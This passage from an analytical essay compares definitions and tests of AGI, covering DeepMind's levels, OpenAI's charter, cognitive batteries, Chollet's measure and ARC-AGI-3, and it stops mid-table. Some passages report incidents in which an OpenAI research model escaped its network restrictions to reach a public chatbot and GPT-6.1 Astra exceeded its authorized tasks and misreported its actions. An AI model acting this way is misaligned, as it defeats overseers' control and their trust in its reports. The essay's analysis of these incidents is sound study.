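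Morris and colleagues would deny a system a level if testers found tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that a system cannot do a task, testers have to try several methods of elicitation, and even then someone may find a prompt that works a month later. Published lists of things that AI cannot do often become outdated for this reason, even without new models.

Granting a level requires more than one success, however, because a percentile describes how well a system usually does. Suppose a program solves one in ten problems of a certain kind. If its developer runs it 50 times, the chance of getting at least one success to show is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. But if the median skilled adult solves six such problems in ten, the program is still far below the Competent threshold.

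*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, distinguishes a stable capability from an occasional lucky guess using two cut-offs for the probability that a model solves a given problem. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible. At or above a higher value δ, the capability is stable. Between the two, results vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. A single success is good evidence that the probability is above ε but weak evidence that it reaches δ.

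*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise separates claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. A launch-day demonstration usually supports the claim that a capability is partly present, but a place in DeepMind's matrix requires something close to robust presence on most tasks. "Demonstrating" in Principle 4 therefore has to mean producing a series of results, and the length of the series depends on how rare failures must be.

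### DALL-E 2 in skilled and ordinary hands

Principle 4 seems to favour testing a system with the best prompts testers can find, while Principle 5 seems to favour the prompts that ordinary users write. This seems to be why DALL-E 2 has two ratings, Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice. Morris and colleagues treat hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible lettering as limits of the system itself rather than of the prompts, and these limits keep it below the Exceptional level.

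Harding and Sharadin distinguish a system's generic ability from the ability it has in a particular deployment. If a developer puts a perfect content filter around a model that can write hate speech, the model keeps its generic ability, but the filter masks it and the product as a whole cannot write hate speech. It is also possible to have an ability in a particular setting without the generic ability. Someone with no general skill at spotting forgeries could hold down a job at an auction house that handles only vases he has memorised.

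What a model can do may differ from what most people can do with it. Skilled prompt writers have shown that DALL-E 2 can produce Expert pictures, but most people cannot get such pictures from it. A rating based on the model's capability and a rating based on typical use can therefore both be correct, though a single table has room for only one of them.

For a narrow tool, the choice of rating matters little. Principle 3 gives a good reason to rate a general system by the results ordinary users get, because it requires such a system to know when to ask for clarification. An illustrator who receives a vague commission asks the customer what the picture is for. A system that produces good results only for customers who have learned a special way of writing requests lacks part of the illustrator's skill, so its poor results with ordinary users are partly due to its own shortcomings.

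A legal ban is different because it would also stop the illustrator from working. Principles 4 and 5 are compatible if testers ignore obstacles unrelated to skill, such as bans and missing licences, and count those a skilled person would overcome, such as a confused client.

### Does OpenAI's charter require deployment?

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on results and that economic value can be measured. They object that it may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that it carries an "implied need for deployment", since a system produces no economic value until somebody uses it.

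The text of the charter does not settle whether a demonstrated capability counts before deployment. "Economically valuable" may simply pick out the kinds of work that count, in which case a system could outperform people at them in a test, as a new car can outperform its rivals on a track before anyone has bought one. OpenAI's conduct fits that reading. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was released that day only to a limited set of organisations, so nobody could yet have measured its effect on most of the world's valuable work. The claim is evidence of how OpenAI understands its definition, though a company with a model to sell has an interest in the reading that it can satisfy sooner.

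Another problem with the deployment reading is that deployment changes what work is worth, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. When machines make a task cheap, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines have not taken over.

Suppose a system outperforms people at tasks that earn 60 of every 100 dollars paid for work, which meets the charter's threshold of "most". Employers then deploy it, and the price of those tasks falls by three quarters while the amount of work stays the same. The tasks now earn 15 dollars and all other work still earns 40, so the system outperforms people at only 15/55, or about 27%, of work by value and no longer qualifies as an AGI. OpenAI could avoid this by using the tasks and prices from a date before deployment, but the charter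 would then define AGI by what a system is able to do, as Principle 4 does.

### The argument that effects depend on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that no capability threshold deserves the importance people give to AGI. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and whose use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because companies first had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to adapt their laws. In slides for a talk, included in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies the same point to testing, arguing that there is a big gap between models and products and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products are useful.

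They apply this to the charter, arguing that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work is a property of the state of the world and not of any system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a "category error". For example, they say society will not let AI systems run large experiments on people, so no system can do the whole job of a medical researcher, however capable it is. They conclude that people can judge only in retrospect whether a system was an AGI.

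Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose defining AGI by deployment. They think definitions based on impact are useless for planning, because they can only be applied after the slow process of deployment that people wanted to anticipate. They also object to definitions based on benchmarks, which encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful. They would rather have businesses and governments stop treating AGI as a milestone.

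DeepMind's side can answer with a distinction from the same essay. Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and call it an intrinsic property of the system. Power, the ability to change the environment, depends on what people allow the system to do. The ban on medical experiments limits the system's power but has no bearing on whether it could design and interpret the experiments as well as a median researcher, just as a surgeon who moves to a country where she has no licence still knows how to operate. If capability is intrinsic, there is no reason to wait for hindsight to judge it. The conclusion that AGI is visible only in retrospect follows only if its effects are part of its definition, which DeepMind rejects in Principle 4.

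Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, which concerns evidence. They doubt that anyone can simulate the messy real world well enough to test whether a system could automate real work. If they are right, a system may have the capability before deployment, but nobody can provide the demonstration that Principle 4 requires until it is deployed. Principle 5 adds to the difficulty because it requires tests to resemble real work, and the closer the resemblance, the more of the world a test has to reproduce.

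How serious this is depends on the task. Graders can judge most of what matters about a software patch or a translated contract without deploying anything. But running a department for a year depends on colleagues, suppliers and events that no laboratory reproduces well. Testers can assess some of this before deployment through supervised trials in real settings. DeepMind's definition may also be easier to satisfy than the charter's, because it counts cognitive tasks rather than whole jobs.

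The two sides also disagree about whether capability matters before anyone adopts a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even very capable AI under control by limiting its power. An incident reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* complicates this. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was in training and supposedly offline used a weakness in its network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the environment was badly designed and that people regained control. But a more capable system is likely to find more such weaknesses, so the people who design its environment do not fully control its power. This is a reason to measure capability early, whether or not anyone calls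 the system AGI.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a capable system that stayed in the laboratory

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Mint adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

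According to Digital Trends, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to balance a model's ability to push through obstacles with the need for it to stay within its permitted scope.

That pattern suggests a failure of propensity. Burnell and colleagues use the term for what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do, and include its willingness to take risks. If a model becomes more persistent and less restrained at the same time, its tendencies appear to have changed. Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports the same interpretation. If an output is directed at finishing the job and not at staying within bounds, it doesn't show that the model was unable to stay within bounds.

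It is arguably a failure of capability too. Principle 3 makes knowing when to ask for help a requirement for generality, and Burnell and colleagues list inhibition, the ability to hold back, among the cognitive abilities that a general system needs. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra could not identify the limits of its authority, or failed to keep track of its own actions and so misreported them. Testers could check by asking it, before each risky step, whether the step was within its instructions. If it answered correctly and then overstepped, the fault would lie in its propensity. A wrong answer would mean that at least part of the fault lay in its capability. OpenAI's word "deceptive" implies that the model had the right information and misstated it, but an inaccurate report alone does not prove that. Propensity is the more likely explanation of the published facts, but they do not rule out a lack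 of capability.

Propensity is also harder to certify than capability. OpenAI reports that, in its test based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A single success is evidence of capability, even alongside a failure, which may be an accident of testing. Restraint is harder to show because a single serious failure is evidence against it, and a long run of good behaviour may only mean that the testers did not find the situation that triggers bad behaviour.

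Whether exceeding its authority lowers a system's level depends on how graders define success. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 office tasks but exceeds its authority in 20 of those 80, while the median professional completes 70 without doing so. The model beats the median if graders look only at the finished work, but it scores 60 and falls short if they fail every task in which it exceeded its authority. Principle 5 supports the stricter rule, since an employer would not accept accounts that a bookkeeper completed by breaking into a supplier's computer.

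Shelving the model does not affect its status under Principle 4. It would count as an AGI if somebody had shown that it performs at the required level on most cognitive tasks, although outsiders could not check a demonstration that OpenAI kept to itself. Shelving is also irrelevant under the charter if "outperform" refers to ability. The charter does not mention authorisation, and its phrase "highly autonomous" might even count in favour of a model that carries on without permission. If the charter requires realised economic value, a model that nobody uses cannot qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider the question premature even if OpenAI had released the model on schedule.

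Nearly two months later, OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a model for complex professional projects, such as building financial models, and explains that OpenAI had scrapped the previous update to establish stronger safeguards. If a capability counts only once it is deployed, GPT-6.2 Astra became a candidate for AGI that week and GPT-6.1 Astra did not, even if both could do the same work.

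## Cognitive test batteries: which people, which pass mark, how many tasks

To place a system, released or not, on DeepMind's matrix, testers have to make three decisions that Morris and colleagues left open: which tasks to use, what share of them the system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. Principle 3 implies that metacognitive tasks are compulsory, but Morris and colleagues leave this as a question when they discuss testing. They did not write the task list themselves because they thought such a complex job needed people from many organisations and disciplines.

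They also decline to set the share of tasks required. They give 90% as a possible rule but call the right figure an open research question. They expect it to be below 100% because people are uneven too, and because a system with broad but imperfect abilities would still have large effects. Neither reason helps in choosing between 95% and 75%. Their practical rule requires only a majority of the benchmark, less than the very high share they forecast.

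### One system, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as Competent can depend on the share of tasks it must pass. Suppose a system performs at percentiles 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 70, 60, 55, 30 and 5 of skilled adults on ten tasks. The Competent level requires the 50th percentile, which the system reaches on eight of them.

| Rule | The system's result | Competent? |
|---|---|---|
| The average must reach 50 | 69.5 | Yes |
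| More than half of the tasks must reach 50 | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| At least 90% of the tasks must reach 50 | 8 of 10 | No |
| Every task must reach 50 | The lowest is 5 | No |

The average rule and the majority rule give the same result here, but they can differ. A system at the 99th percentile on four tasks and the 20th on the other six has an average percentile of 51.6, so it passes under the average rule but fails most of the tasks.

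Testers could also fix the share of tasks and find the highest percentile the system reaches on that many. The invented system reaches the 70th percentile on six of the ten tasks, the 55th on eight, the 30th on nine and the 5th on all ten. A headline about the same results could therefore put the system at the 70th percentile or the 5th, depending on the share chosen.

Making a task compulsory could fail a system that the lenient rules would pass. Many people would refuse to call the system general if its score of 5 were for learning new skills, whatever its other scores, but few would object if the 5 were for writing limericks.

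Averaging percentiles also has a defect, because percentiles are ranks and most people's scores are close to the middle. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 94th percentile to the 99th requires about six times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 55th, but both add five points to a sum of percentiles. If testers instead average the underlying scores and then convert the result to a percentile, the invented system gets about 78 rather than 69.5.

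### Percentiles of which people?

Every figure in the example also depends on the reference group. Suppose 5% of adults can audit a company's accounts, and everyone else would do the job worse than any of them. The median auditor beats the 95% who lack the skill and half of the remaining 5%, so is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. More generally, if a fraction s of adults have a skill, someone who beats a fraction q of the skilled people beats a fraction 1 − s(1 − q) of all adults.

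A system at the 96th percentile of all adults in auditing would beat only the weakest fifth of the people who can do the work, which is far below the Competent level. The choice of comparison group hardly matters for skills that nearly everyone has. If 95% of adults can do a task, the median skilled adult is at the 52.5th percentile of all adults.

### Would any person pass?

The objection that no single person would meet the Competent standard across most skills is sound for specialised trades. If 5% of adults have each of ten skills, a randomly chosen adult has a 2.5% chance of reaching the skilled median in any one of them. If the skills are also unrelated, the chance of reaching it in six or more is about one in 21 million. Real skills are related, since an accountant is more likely than a baker to understand contracts. But training takes years, and nobody has time to learn more than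 a few trades.

The result is different for things that every adult can do, such as remembering a story or following an argument. By definition, half of all people reach the median on each task. If results on different tasks were unrelated, about 38% of people would reach it on at least six tasks out of ten, 1% on at least nine, and 0.1% on all ten. In practice, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would reach the median on all ten.

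Many people would therefore pass a test that requires success on most everyday abilities, but nobody would pass one that requires success on most of a list of trades. Requiring the median on every task excludes most people, even when the abilities are common. To rule out crippling weaknesses without excluding most people, testers could require the median on most tasks and a much lower minimum, such as the 10th percentile, on the rest.

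### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose to test faculties, the mental abilities that people bring to many different tasks. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses or from text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
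- **Memory:** keeping information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back, and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving in particular fields and social cognition, combine several of these. Each faculty has parts; memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk on the next trip to the shop and discarding outdated information. Burnell and colleagues offer the list as a hypothesis drawn from psychology and neuroscience, and expect to revise it.

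Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** It attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty, which vary in format and in how hard people find them. As far as possible, each task should isolate one ability. The tasks should also be held out, meaning that testers keep them private so that the system cannot have met the answers in training. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.
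2. **Test people.** A large sample does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. It should represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree.
3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. They report ten figures, with the uncertainty around each.

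The uncertainty can be large. A test meant for reasoning may partly measure reading, and a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a long one. The top of the scale is particularly hard to measure because, in a sample of 200 people, only two determine where the 99th percentile begins. Burnell and colleagues say a system at that level would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

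The protocol compares a system with adults who have a secondary education, whereas the 2023 framework compared it with adults who had the relevant skill. The change follows partly from testing faculties instead of tasks, since everyone has some memory and attention and there is no separate skilled group to compare with. But the taxonomy also lists legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory. On questions about contract law, the median adult with a secondary education sets a much lower standard than the median lawyer. A system could therefore beat the median in all ten faculties and still fall short of the Competent AGI standard on many professional tasks.

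The new standard is stricter in other respects. Competent AGI requires a system to reach the median on "most" tasks, whereas Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means falling below the median, most people would fail to match it too. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the abilities found across the human species, or to weaknesses much more severe than those of ordinary people.

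Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample and would probably perform well in many real-world contexts. They do not say that it could do most jobs. The comparison with half of the sample is correct for each faculty separately, but it understates the system's whole profile, because far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten.

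### Results so far

Many of the tests the protocol needs did not exist when DeepMind published it. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition to create them on Kaggle, a data-science contest website, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind promised the results for 1 June. No full ten-faculty profile of any system appears to be public.

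The closest work is *AwarenessBench* (2026), a separate project that compares language models with three groups of people who have at least a secondary education. The best model scored higher than all three groups on nine functions, or 69.2% of those tested, which implies 13 in total. That model would pass under a majority rule but fail under a 90% rule, much like the invented system above. The models still lagged in metacognition and self-awareness, and parts of metacognition are prerequisites under Principle 3.

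*AwarenessBench* also reports that people's scores varied much less than the models'. Averaged over the functions, the range was 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. Part of that gap may come from the method, since averaging each group's scores removes the differences between its members. DeepMind's protocol would avoid this problem by comparing each system with the full distribution of individual people's scores.

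### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a battery that produces a single number. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory on which the battery is based. The theory sorts human abilities into a hierarchy. Researchers built it from a century of data showing which test results rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

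Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten domains a maximum of 10 points, and 100 points in total means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
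| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

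Many of the questions are easy for people. One asks whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another asks the system to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5's scores are still uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

These scores are for systems that newer ones have since replaced. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed 27% and 57%, with no score for a later model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the original figures. The low marks for memory and vision therefore don't show what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

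The battery also lacks the human sample that DeepMind's protocol requires. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand and publish an estimate. Testers can use new questions, which makes the definition harder to game, but two graders may disagree. A score of 100% represents somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5's total therefore doesn't show how far it was behind an actual graduate. If typical graduates scored 80 on this battery, GPT-5 would be 23 points behind them, rather than the 43 points it is behind a perfect score.

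The two projects also disagree about workarounds. Language models can keep a long conversation or a whole code base in working memory, and can look up facts they can't recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide missing abilities. Under DeepMind's first principle, it shouldn't matter how a system gets the right answer. Yet Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that when a system answers a history question by searching the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. A user who wants the answer may not care, but the difference matters if a later task depends on something no search engine holds, such as what a client said last month.

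### Adding up or taking the worst

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

The total also depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues divide the domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* traces the ten domains to McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities, from which they dropped six physical or sensory ones. Long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability in McGrew's list but two domains in the AGI score. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

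A family of averages can make weaknesses count for more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the generalised mean to the domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. With two domain scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 50. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 30. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 18, and as p falls without limit the result approaches 10, the lower of the two scores. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the current one.)

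The criticism of simple addition is convincing, but the 24% figure is less so. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but the result depends heavily on the replacement value, and using 1% instead would raise it to about 39%. The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% adds three points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean to about 54%.

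Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of cognitive abilities have no common scale, so their closeness could be a coincidence.

Under worst-case scoring, a high score cannot make up for a low one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) defines a version in which a system's score for a family of abilities is its lowest score on any test battery for that family. A system that scores 80, 75 and 40 on three memory batteries therefore has a memory score of 40. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in every family, and must still meet it when testers make controlled changes to the tests. The proposal is theoretical and includes no data from real systems.

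This rule suits uses where a single failure can cause harm. A hospital would not accept a system that forgot which patient has which allergy, however well it diagnosed illness. But the rule gives the least reliable test the most influence, because one battery with faulty answers can lower the whole result. Random error can also lower it. If a system is truly above the median in ten faculties, and each measurement has an independent 5% chance of placing it below, it will appear to fail at least one about 40% of the time. Adding a battery can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so a benchmark that keeps growing, as Morris and colleagues want, would gradually become harder to pass.

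Fourati also objects to using the lowest score alone because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. It would show no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which both scored zero for memory storage. A profile with a minimum for each ability shows progress in any of them, and a system that falls below any minimum still doesn't qualify for the level.

### The same claim under different definitions

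*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 audit of AGI definitions, shows these choices deciding a dispute over the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, the audit found that the claim held only under definitions that count performance on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines had replaced workers, and critics who reject the concept of AGI refused to answer yes or no.

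The claim sounds strong because it combines a demanding reference person with a lenient rule about the number of tasks. "A well-educated adult" comes from a definition that requires mastery in all ten domains, while "many" tasks can be fewer than half. The audit recommends asking which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort a claim assumes. One person chose and scored the definitions, and nobody else has yet tested the scoring, so the exact verdicts are tentative, but the mismatch in the claim is visible without any scoring.

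The audit also covers who wrote a standard, who profits from it, who certifies the results, and who may revise it. These questions apply to DeepMind, which builds AI systems and has designed a protocol for judging them. The outside auditor that Burnell and colleagues propose would help with certification, but somebody would still have to decide which faculties count and where to set the pass mark, and a company has an interest in both decisions.

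### From faculties to real work

Batteries fit Principle 4 well, since they need no deployment, but they fit Principle 5 badly. In 2023 Morris and colleagues cautioned that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers, and expected open-ended, interactive tasks to resemble real work better than adapted intelligence tests. Meredith Ringel Morris is also an author of the 2026 protocol. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to demonstrate how each faculty relates to practical performance. They have plausible reasons to expect a connection, for instance that a system would probably struggle with long jobs if it cannot plan, or with complicated dealings between people if it has poor social understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious and say that their score does not directly predict automation.

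A short test can support broad conclusions about people because those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Somebody who remembers a long list of digits is more likely than average to follow a complicated argument. AI systems show a related pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in initial training. But a bigger model can be better than a smaller one at everything and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. GPT-5's mathematics score, for example, would be a poor guide to whether it can remember what it was taught the day before.

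Testing each faculty separately also leaves out part of what makes work difficult, which is using several at once. An office manager, for example, has to notice that an instruction is ambiguous, remember who can clarify it, and choose a good moment to ask, all while doing something else. The two composite faculties in DeepMind's taxonomy only partly address this. Even a low score is hard to interpret, because a system that cannot store memories might still finish a week-long job by keeping notes in a file. Whether it can depends on the job and the harness, and a memory test given without the file would not show this.

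Researchers could supply the missing evidence by giving the same systems both a cognitive battery and realistic jobs from collections of professional work such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They could then compare systems that differ mainly in one faculty, such as planning. If systems with weak planning scores failed more of the long jobs, employers could learn something useful from the battery. If they finished those jobs as often as the others, a low planning score would be a poor reason to deny them a level on a scale meant to reflect tasks that people value.

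## Tests on unfamiliar tasks: GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

A system can do well on a battery of cognitive tests, or on a realistic job, because its developer trained it on thousands of similar examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that such a result is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at almost any known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

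Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough recorded play it could master the game, but it would be useless at a different one. People misjudge such programs because they reason about them as they would about a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a program that plays it well need not be. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

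He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over many tasks, with more weight for the tasks that people value.

- **Skill** is the level of performance the system has to reach.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. If that program also passes the final test, the difficulty is zero.
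- **Priors** are the share of the solution already built into the system.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. A slow learner, who needs the same lesson several times, accumulates more of it.

Suppose two systems reach the required skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.8. The first scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the second 0.5/1.0 = 0.5, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task although both do it equally well. (Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can compute these quantities exactly.)

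### What becomes of the pass mark

DeepMind's matrix would put those two systems in the same cell, since Principle 1 disregards how a system acquired its abilities. The matrix and Chollet's measure differ most on a system built with every professional skill already installed. Such a system would pass most of the tasks that Competent AGI requires but score poorly on Chollet's measure, because it would have almost nothing left to learn.

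Chollet still needs a threshold, because he holds that comparing learning efficiency makes sense only between systems that reach the same fixed level of skill. He suggests using the level of a human expert. The systems are then compared by how much information each used to reach that level.

He also accepts that performance alone is the right measure when people only want the specified task done. A law firm that needs contracts drafted has no reason to care whether the skill came from insight or from a million old contracts, until a new statute makes the old contracts a bad guide. DeepMind's framework partly covers that case by including the ability to learn among the required tasks, but it doesn't limit how much practice the learning may take.

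*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Most people would not consider a historian who knows an enormous amount unintelligent for being slow to pick up new card games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns of practical problems too. Existing systems may trivially meet performance-based definitions because these are too loose, and Chollet's definition may be so narrow that its test measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

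### ARC-AGI-3

In Chollet's first puzzles, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder set in 2025. Both sets were supposed to resist memorisation, since every puzzle is different and the official test puzzles are private. The foundation now believes that training on similar puzzles has raised these scores too, whether or not developers intended it, because a model can generate millions of such puzzles, check its own answers and train on the results. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, used the right colour names for the puzzles' number codes, though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

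*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's answer, a collection of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and draw only on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Twenty-five games are public. The rest are private and harder, and the foundation uses 55 of them, the Semi-Private set, to test commercial models.

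The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit, plus a small bonus if it beats the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The foundation then averages the level scores, weighting each by its level number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first.

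Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of ten actions. If a system finishes the first two levels in ten actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last, its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%. With weights of 1 to 5, its game score is 4.75/15, or about 32%, even though it completed four of the five levels. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring heavily penalizes aimless exploration.

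### Which people set the baseline

The foundation's summary of its human tests, "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", means only that at least two people out of a panel of about ten solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which members of the public played in San Francisco for about $130 a session. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only two out of 14 solved one of the hardest. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

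The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Players who got stuck don't count, so the reference group resembles DeepMind's "skilled adults" more than the general public. If four in ten people finish a game, the median finisher on its last level is at the 80th percentile of everyone who tried. The foundation first used the second-best player's number of actions, but switched to the median because one lucky choice early in a game could set a standard that good players had no fair chance of meeting. The switch, together with the bonus for beating the baseline, raised scores by only half a percentage point.

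When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings and reasoning traces of two later models, both of which scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook the game for Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 cleared one opening level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

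### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation published its results the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had run the model on the Semi-Private set with two harnesses and six settings for the amount of reasoning. Four of the settings show the pattern:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
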